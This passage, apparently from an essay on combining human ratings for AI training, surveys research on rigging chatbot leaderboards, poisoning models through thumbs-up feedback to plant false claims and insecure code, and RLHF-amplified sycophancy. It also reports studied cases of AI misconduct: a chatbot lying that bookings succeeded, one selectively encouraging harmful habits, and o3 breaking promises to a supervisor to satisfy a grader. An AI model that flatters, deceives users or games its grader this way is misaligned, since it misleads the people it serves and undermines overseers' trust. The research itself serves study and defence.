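| Everyone who likes both keeps only their favourite | 460 | 421 |

These raters prefer A, so they could drop B and still be sincere. But that would be a reaction to other people's ratings, and people who rate by simple liking don't react, because the arrival of the 41 doesn't change how much they like B. The habit that keeps them from exploiting what they know about other ratings also keeps them from defending the result against a group. Some may approve only their favourite, but they would have done so before the attack too, so the count of 500 for B already reflects it.

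Voters who followed Laslier's Leader Rule would do better. If a poll showed B just ahead of A, those who preferred A to B would not approve B. But raters rarely see the poll they would need to follow this rule.

### How large the group has to be

To overcome a lead of four percentage points, a group must make up just under 4 percent of all raters, itself included, however many sincere raters there are. When opinion is evenly divided, a much smaller share may be enough. Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012), in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, study a broad family of voting rules with randomly drawn votes. Under certain conditions, a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters almost never has the power to change the result, and a much larger group almost always does. The square root is about 32 for 1,000 voters (3.2 percent) and 1,000 for a million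 voters (0.1 percent).

In training, the group can make the model produce B more often without B overtaking A in the ratings. In the ideal case described earlier, with β at 10 and two initially equally likely outputs, the sincere ratings would make the model produce A about 60 percent of the time and B about 40 percent. The 41 extra raters would make the split roughly even. A group of 20 would not change the winner of an election, but in training it would raise B's share to about 45 percent.

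Changing how ratings are combined may not help. Even the median, which protects against a single rater who exaggerates, moves if a group is large enough to change which rating is in the middle.

### Vote rigging on a public leaderboard

The best evidence on organised rating comes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then fits a score *ξ* to each model so that the predicted chance of A beating B is

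e^(*ξ*_A) / (e^(*ξ*_A) + e^(*ξ*_B)).

These votes are pairwise choices rather than approvals, and they are used to rank models, not to train them. But anyone can vote, most voters have no stake in the result, and a high rank is valuable publicity for a developer.

Close contests can depend on very few votes. In one set of Chatbot Arena data, removing two votes (0.003 percent of the total) moved the runner-up into first place, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). In both votes, the runner-up had lost to a much weaker model.

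To favour a particular model, a manipulator has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that simple software could do this for most models with more than 95 percent accuracy. In their simulations, moving a model up or down one place usually took fewer than 1,000 dishonest votes, and moving one from fifth to first took about 3,100. Weak models had fewer votes and were easier to move. The lowest-ranked model tested rose four places with 381 votes.

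A manipulator can also raise a model's ranking by voting in comparisons that don't include it. If model A has often beaten model C, a vote that makes C look stronger makes A's past wins count for more. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with about 1.7 million real votes. When the manipulator could identify every model, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places on average. Rigging only the comparisons that involved the model raised it by about four.

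When the researchers added 100,000 honest votes from ordinary users, the manipulated models lost only about one place on average. Ordinary users vote on the answers in front of them, and they have no reason to correct for somebody else's campaign.

All of these were simulations. In January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang, Nasr and their co-authors that they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the rankings. The site already had some protection against automated voting, which the simulations left out.

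### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Manipulators who can choose the questions can raise a model's ranking while voting honestly. Suppose a model has won 4,500 of its 10,000 comparisons, or 45 percent, but wins 80 percent of those in Hungarian. Its supporters add 1,000 prompts in Hungarian and vote honestly on all of them. The model wins 800, which raises its overall rate to about 48 percent and moves it above a rival at 47 percent.

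Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the language in which it ranked highest and added up to 10,000 comparisons in that language, equal to about 10 percent of the data. Models rose by as many as 15 places, one from 33rd to 18th with prompts in Hungarian and another from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. As few as 500 added prompts could change the rankings.

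The same method works with categories that are harder for a website to spot than a sudden flood of Hungarian. When the researchers divided prompts by whether they called for qualities such as creativity or specialist knowledge, models still rose by up to 14 places. The added prompts can also distort later tests if developers reuse them to evaluate new models.

The simulation may overstate what a real campaign could achieve. The researchers added copies of existing comparisons, in any language that had at least 20. With about 40 languages to choose from, a model's results in its best one may be partly luck, which new prompts wouldn't repeat. Consistent with this, the models that rose furthest tended to have few comparisons in their best language.

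Dishonest voting was somewhat more effective, with gains of up to 20 places for the same number of votes. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2 percent of the data. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate. The same gains might take about 100,000 votes on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million.

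Fleisig and colleagues also tested adding copies of other models to the leaderboard, which corresponds to adding a paraphrase to a set of outputs. Ten well-chosen copies could raise a model by up to 15 places, and combining copies with chosen prompts could raise one by up to 45 places.

Approval ballots would not prevent this kind of manipulation. A model's average approval rate depends on which prompts are in the data, even if a rater's approval of any one answer does not. A reward model trained mostly on prompts that suit short answers may also overrate short answers elsewhere.

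### False facts in user feedback

In training, a small group can choose a subject that nobody else is rating, so there are no honest ratings to offset its dishonest ones. On a leaderboard, honest votes at least affect the same scores as dishonest votes.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary users could plant false claims in a model using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained small open models on a mix of malicious and ordinary feedback, mainly with KTO, a method that learns from single good and bad labels. One false claim concerned an invented animal called a "wag". When 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose the false claim over the truth in 51 to 65 percent of two-option questions, up from 5 percent before training. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked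 only that score would have missed the attack.

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34 percent of the time without any malicious ratings, and 73 percent of the time with 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary feedback is mostly about other subjects and doesn't counteract them. Most sincere raters have never been asked about wags, so their honest ratings don't protect the model on that subject.

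The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40 percent of them malicious, it didn't repeat the false claims about animals or financial news. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, it repeated a false claim in 16 percent of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant. With 200 malicious examples out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60 percent of its open-ended answers. It could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more common.

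The researchers also tried DPO, which learns from pairs of outputs. They call the results comparable, but report a figure of only 11 percent for two-option questions. They did not test commercial models, whose developers may filter feedback before using it. They also did not mix the malicious ratings with the millions of ordinary ones that a large company might have, so the finding that only the number of malicious ratings matters may not hold at that scale.

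### Fake accounts and verified identity

The 41 raters in the example could be 41 people or one person with 41 accounts. Requiring a login tied to a phone number or another existing account makes it more expensive for one person to run many accounts. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate that if an attack takes *N* actions and each account may perform *m*, the attacker needs *N*/*m* accounts, rounded up. In their simulation, moving a model from fifth to first took about 206,000 prompts, because the model seldom appeared in the random pairings. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts.

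Such a limit also prevents one enthusiastic user from supplying a large share of the ratings, but it discards honest ratings. Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting it by how much ordinary users vote, for instance at the median, which would restrict about half of them. Requiring logins has a drawback too, because people may use a website differently once they are no longer anonymous. Neither measure stops 41 real people who have agreed on what to approve, and the researchers concede that a wealthy attacker could hire many users.

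Another approach is to make extra accounts useless. Voting theorists call a rule "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by voting more than once. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) combines this with a second condition, that nobody can do better by not voting. If a second account submits an exact copy of someone's vote, the copy can't improve the result for that person under the first condition or make it worse under the second. So if the person is never indifferent between two different results, the copy must leave the result unchanged.

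Such a rule can respond to which opinions people hold but not to how many people hold each one, so it can't count approvals. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a proof for the case in which people accept or reject several items and their view of each item doesn't depend on the others. If the rule must also be strategyproof, treat all items alike and allow every possible outcome, it must either pass every item that gets at least one vote or pass only the items that everyone votes for. In the example with 1,041 raters, the first rule would accept both outputs and the second would reject both.

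Adding chance to the voting rule helps little. A 2008 result by Vincent Conitzer covers rules that treat all voters and all options alike. The best of these picks two options at random, chooses one if every voter prefers it to the other, and otherwise tosses a coin between them. With thousands of raters, the coin toss would nearly always decide the outcome.

Developers can also require money or effort for each vote, so that casting extra votes isn't worthwhile. But that would deter honest raters who care only a little, while a company promoting its own product might be willing to pay.

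### Choosing raters at random

An organised group has most influence when raters volunteer, because all its members can turn up. If a developer instead invited 1,000 people at random from a million users, the chance of inviting any of the 41 would be about 4 percent. Conitzer and colleagues recommend drawing on methods for selecting citizens' assemblies, which aim to make a small group representative of a population.

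Random selection limits a group to its share of the population, but only if the people invited agree to take part. Suppose 1 percent of users support a campaign. If all of them accept the invitation and only a tenth of other users do, the supporters will make up about 9 percent of the panel. The developer can reduce this problem by paying people well and following up with those who don't reply, but this raises the cost per rating.

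A random panel also introduces sampling error. If the whole population had the same mix of opinions as the 1,000 sincere raters, a random panel of 1,000 would fail to put A ahead about 6 percent of the time, even without manipulation. Selecting raters at random also doesn't protect the choice of prompts from manipulation, unless the developer samples the prompts too.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups, such as languages, and giving each group equal weight. Adding prompts in Hungarian would then not change Hungarian's weight. But a language few people use would count as much as English.

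### Discarding suspicious votes

Websites can also look for votes that don't fit the usual pattern. Min and colleagues tried ignoring any vote for a model that past results gave less than a 30 percent chance of winning. With this filter, the most effective forms of rigging raised a model six or seven places instead of about ten. But the filter also discards honest votes. If one model wins 75 percent of its honest comparisons with another, the filter deletes the other 25 percent and makes the stronger model seem to win every time.

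Looking for suspicious people is no more reliable than looking for suspicious votes. In the same study, manipulators who mixed some ordinary votes with the rigged ones usually escaped detection and lost little of their influence. A sincere rater with unusual tastes can't avoid suspicion this way without rating dishonestly.

### Requiring approval from opposed groups

Another defence is to require support from people who usually disagree, as in the experiment with balanced political answers. A campaign from one side could not then succeed by numbers alone. The social network X does this with Community Notes, short corrections that volunteers write and rate. Its software predicts each rating as

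*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where *μ* reflects how generous raters are in general, *i*ᵤ how generous this rater is, and *i*ₙ how helpful the note is. The last term is the rater's political leaning multiplied by the note's. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its leaning is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Suppose a note has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a leaning of 0.6, and *μ* is 0.17. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rater of average generosity with a leaning of 0.6 would rate it 0.73, and one with a leaning of −0.6 would rate it 0.01. The software attributes the high ratings from people who share the note's leaning to politics and doesn't publish the note, however many of them approve it.

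A rule that makes notes hard to promote can also make them easy to block. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran the real Community Notes software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 20 percent of raters worked together against helpful notes with one political leaning, none of those notes appeared, while other notes were hardly affected. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5 percent of raters working together could block nearly all the targeted notes.

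The software tries to exclude bad raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the final decisions less than two thirds of the time. This worked well when bad raters were rare. In a version where they attacked helpful notes of every kind without coordinating, the safeguard failed once they reached about 12 percent. By then they had changed the final decisions, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

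Even without manipulation, the system is slow and strict. In most of the simulations with only honest raters, more than 40 percent of helpful notes remained unpublished. On X, 8.3 percent of notes submitted between January 2021 and January 2025 were published, after an average delay of 26 hours. Part of the problem may be that each person rates only a few notes. In a smaller test where everyone rated everything, the software missed only about 1 percent of the helpful ones. A developer could have every member of a panel rate a few hundred outputs, but not millions of chatbot replies.

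Giving two groups an equal say can also make the smaller one an easy target. Suppose the 1,000 sincere raters are split into groups of 800 and 200, and that in each group 54 percent approve A and 50 percent approve B. The developer scores A and B by multiplying the two groups' approval rates, as in Anthropic's experiment with public principles. If the organised raters count as members of the larger group, it takes 67 of them to put B ahead. If they can pass as members of the smaller group, it takes only 17, compared with 41 under a simple count.

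### Keeping totals and rules secret

Developers could hide the running totals or the rule for combining ratings. Hiding the totals makes it harder for a group to know how many accounts it needs or whether its campaign is working. But the 41 raters don't need the totals, because approving only B is their best choice whatever the count. Raters who might respond by withdrawing their approval of B would need them.

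Chatbot Arena's rankings are public, and manipulators can use them to imitate ordinary voters. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose publishing slightly inaccurate rankings to expose anyone who copies them. Larger inaccuracies expose more manipulators but also mislead everyone who consults the rankings for honest reasons.

A more basic weakness of keeping the rule secret is that developers often can't guarantee secrecy, as Conitzer and colleagues warn. Employees can leak the rule, and outsiders can learn about it by submitting ratings and watching how the model changes. A group that only wants to promote B hardly needs to know the rule anyway, since approving B will help B under almost any reasonable rule.

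Keeping a rating system secret also makes it harder for outsiders to find its weaknesses before manipulators do. Truong and colleagues could test the Community Notes software because X publishes its code and data. They could not test the similar systems at Meta and TikTok, which do not publish theirs.

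## How a model trained on approval exploits what raters like

The candidates in an election stay the same no matter how people vote, but training on approvals changes the options because the model writes new outputs that resemble the highest-scoring ones. If raters reliably approve of some quality in an answer, such as a friendly tone, the model produces more of it, whether or not it makes the answers better. Politicians also adapt to voters, but a model in training can write and score thousands of answers before the next person rates one.

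A model trained on ratings based on liking can end up exploiting them, even if every rater is sincere and nobody is running a campaign. This counts against the argument's third premise, that nobody can manipulate such ratings.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. One answer politely agrees and another corrects the mistake. If 65 percent of raters approve the first and 55 percent approve the second, a reward model that predicts approval perfectly scores them 0.65 and 0.55. In the ideal case from earlier sections, with both answers equally likely before training, the trained model agrees with the user 73 percent of the time when β is 10 and 95 percent when β is 30, even though most raters approved the correction.

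Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let *p* be the share of the original model's answers that agree with a user's false belief. Let *m*₁ be the average of e^(β*r*) among those answers, where *r* is the score, and let *m*₀ be the same average among answers that correct the user. After training, the share of answers that agree is

*pm*₁ / (*pm*₁ + (1 − *p*)*m*₀).

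Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when *m*₁ is greater than *m*₀. If the original model almost never accepts the mistake, training has little to amplify.

Because these are averages of exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose half of the original answers agree, and the other half are corrections that each score 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0.4, and one in ten is charming enough to score 0.9. The agreeing answers average 0.45, so raters like the corrections better on average. With β at 1, training slightly lowers the share of agreeing answers, from 50 to 49 percent. With β at 10, it raises the share to 85 percent, mostly by making the charming answers more common.

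Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. On the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic. On the other prompts, it made sycophancy rarer. Training on ratings can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the scores favour.

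Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should matter more when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up buttons. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect such ratings to make models more sycophantic than ratings from independent people would, but they did not test this.

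### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

An earlier experiment shows that training on approval can teach a model to deceive users as well as flatter them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small chatbot with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book a trip, but its booking tool always returned an error that they couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. The ratings accurately reflected how satisfied users were with what they had been told.

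In another setting, users described harmful habits to a chatbot that acted as a therapist. Even when only 2 percent of users would approve of encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small minority can rarely decide an election, but it can affect a model's behaviour because the model can give each group the answer it approves of.

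This also makes the problem hard to detect. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment doesn't show how common such users are, because the researchers simulated the ratings and wrote backgrounds that made some users sound gullible.

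### What went wrong with GPT-4o

The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its chatbot on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had held sycophancy back. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

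Other changes probably contributed to the sycophancy along with the thumbs-up data. The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

OpenAI also relied too heavily on approval when it decided whether to release the model. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, and most of OpenAI's other tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy. Asking users whether they are pleased is a poor way to detect sycophancy in a model that training has taught to please them.

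OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to hold back a model with worrying behaviour even if users in a trial liked it.

### Thumbs-up ratings for Meta's AI characters

Meta's team for AI characters used predicted thumbs-up ratings only to help select replies for the characters to imitate. Nie and colleagues explain why they considered these predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward:

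- Users seldom reward a clarifying question, but they often reward the final answer. The model that predicted thumbs-up ratings therefore favoured wordy answers over useful questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies often contain thanks and good wishes. The predictions therefore favoured flattering endings.
- Some types of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others. A model can predict the rating from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
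- The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

When a user enjoys a long conversation and gives its last message a thumbs-up, the rating is sincere, but it applies to the goodbye. Training on it directly would make the characters say goodbye more warmly. Using the ratings only to select replies limits this effect but doesn't remove it, since Shapira and colleagues found that selection can also increase sycophancy.

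Ratings from trained raters have limits too. On prompts from real users, a reward model based mainly on these ratings scored the replies of the characters' twelfth version higher than those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time. This win rate was 50 to 65 percent for successful versions. But in a week-long test of the twelfth version, use per active user fell by 2.9 percent. The twelfth version also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

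Some excesses have causes other than what raters like. In a separate test, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so using them could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### Training that teaches a model to follow its grader

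In the examples so far, training made particular features more common. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

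The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

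| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents' descriptions of the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. Harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, also showed it on average across 14 coding tests, although the trend was weak or unclear in some of them.

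The grader in the documents was a computer program, and the tests mostly involved writing code, so the tests don't show that models treat human raters the same way. Released models also usually receive safety training. But if the tendency carries over, raters who consistently approve what they like would be easy to please, and the model's good behaviour might last only while it expected them to reward it.

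### Whether people generally prefer agreement

It would be wrong to conclude that people simply like flattery and teach it to models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human choices between AI answers. They used an AI judge to measure how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table compares the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected:

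| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are small, and many of the largest occur where agreement is appropriate, such as when the user has made a correct factual claim. The datasets differ most when the user is wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, the gap is +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People also favoured agreement more when the user seemed unwilling to hear a different view.

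The instructions may explain part of the difference. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like. The paid raters for HH-RLHF chose the more helpful answer as if they had asked the question themselves. Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of differing values. But the prompts and the raters also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

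Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human ratings contain a local preference for agreement, not a general one. This fits the finding that most prompts in the study by Shapira and colleagues did not reward agreement with a mistake. A local preference makes the problem narrower, but even a weak average preference can strongly affect a model after training, as the Great Wall example shows. A reward model might also learn from many cases of justified agreement that agreeing is good in general. The study examined existing choices but didn't train a model on them, so it can't show how often this happens.

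Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Shapira and colleagues suggest using feedback from explicit rules or AI models to avoid raters' biases. But when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, some of the instructions rewarded agreement. The ones for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was wrong. For each value, the researchers trained one small model on instructions that emphasised it and another on instructions that played it down. The average difference in unwarranted agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000 steps (39.9 against 36.9 percent). They had picked these 20 values because they were likely to increase unwarranted agreement, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

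Sycophancy can also increase without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Increases for individual models ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points. This is consistent with OpenAI's suspicion that memory made some of GPT-4o's flattery worse.

### Models with politically different users

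Raters' preferences also depend on who they are, and users choose which model to rate. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) draw on an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants earned money for accurate answers.

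To see what such sorting could do, the researchers trained two copies of each of three small models on simulated ratings based on American opinion surveys. One copy's simulated raters were 90 percent Democrats, and the other's were 90 percent Republicans. The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers to 41 percent of the questions for the first model, 21 percent for the second and 12 percent for the third. In every run, the differences on average matched the raters' politics.

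In a further test with an even smaller model, raising the number of simulated raters per question from 10 to 50 increased the share of different answers from 21 to 33 percent, although the political mix stayed the same. Extra ratings from the same kind of people gave training a clearer signal of what those people liked. Replacing each copy's ratings with ratings from the whole population reduced the difference from 32 to 4 percent.

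The 90 to 10 split was a stress test, and real users of competing chatbots are probably less divided. With lighter training, two of the models gave different answers to only 3 to 4 percent of the questions. Törnberg and colleagues also showed in a simulation how the process could reinforce itself, as models that drift apart attract increasingly different users.

Sharing one model between Democrats and Republicans may not solve the problem, because the model could get high approval from both by telling each side what it wants to hear. When the researchers trained models on ratings from both parties and labelled each user by party, one model learned to answer the two groups differently on about a fifth of new questions, but another hardly changed.

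### Whether strategic raters would do better

Raters who respond strategically to one another may be less predictable, and so harder for a model to exploit, but they are still trying to get more of what they like. If they like the wrong thing, their strategy can make the outcome worse.

Suppose 100 people rate two replies to a shopper. One falsely claims that a cheap television has every feature the shopper needs, and the other admits that it lacks one. Nobody can check the claim, so everyone values the false reply at 8 and the honest one at 6. If they approve everything they like, both replies get 100 approvals. In the ideal case, the model then gives both replies equally often, for an average value of 7. Each rater's best response is to approve only replies they value above 7, which is just the false one.

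| How people rate | False reply | Honest reply |
|---|---|---|
| They approve everything they like on reading it | 100 | 100 |
| They give their best response to one another | 100 | 0 |
| They approve what proves useful after the purchase | 0 | 100 |

Strategic rating can help if some raters recognize a false claim. Suppose 60 people believe the claim and approve only the false reply. The other 40 know it is false and prefer the honest reply, but find both pleasant enough to approve. The false reply then leads by 100 approvals to 40, and with β at 10 the model gives the honest reply less than 1 percent of the time. If the 40 notice this and withdraw their approval from the false reply, it leads by only 60 to 40, and the model gives the honest reply 12 percent of the time. But they could have made the same change without knowing the other ratings, by asking which reply would help a shopper.

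### Rating after seeing the consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of letting a rater see consequences before judging. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on the judgments of an AI model that played the customer. For one version, the simulated customer compared conversations as soon as they ended. For the other, it first saw what happened after the purchase, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer required.

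The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two versions. Each person had a requirement to meet, and rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met it. A purchase that failed the requirement counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgments | Chatbot trained on judgments after the outcome |
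|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome. For the first chatbot, these early ratings were not significantly related to how much shoppers had benefited. Seeing one another's ratings would not have helped them choose the better chatbot, because none of the ratings contained information about the outcome.

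The predicted consequences don't have to be perfectly accurate. In Liang and colleagues' method, the model that simulates the outcome doesn't see the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggerated claims can't make a product perform better in the simulation. An ordinary rater has to predict the outcome from the conversation, which can reward the chatbot for sounding optimistic.

Shopping is an easy case, because the buyer soon learns whether a television has the right resolution. It may take years to learn whether advice about a career or a marriage was good, and many other things affect the result. Liang and colleagues accept that their method would need changes for decisions with several stages. A rater who sees the effects after a week can still approve advice that does harm after a year.

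Users already report some consequences without being asked, for instance by telling a chatbot that its code doesn't run. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how useful such comments are. They planted errors in good answers and had AI models revise the answers with and without simulated user comments. A small model fixed 43 percent of the errors without comments and 78 percent with them, while a larger model fixed 86 and 96 percent. With comments from real conversations, the small model's share rose from 26 to 53 percent and the larger model's from 70 to 89 percent. These last results are less certain, because the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human judgment.

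The comments also contained information that an AI judge often missed. In real conversations where only the revision based on the user's comment solved the problem, the judge preferred that revision 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had first removed about half of the comments because they reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Thumbs-down ratings can't be sorted this way because they don't include a reason.
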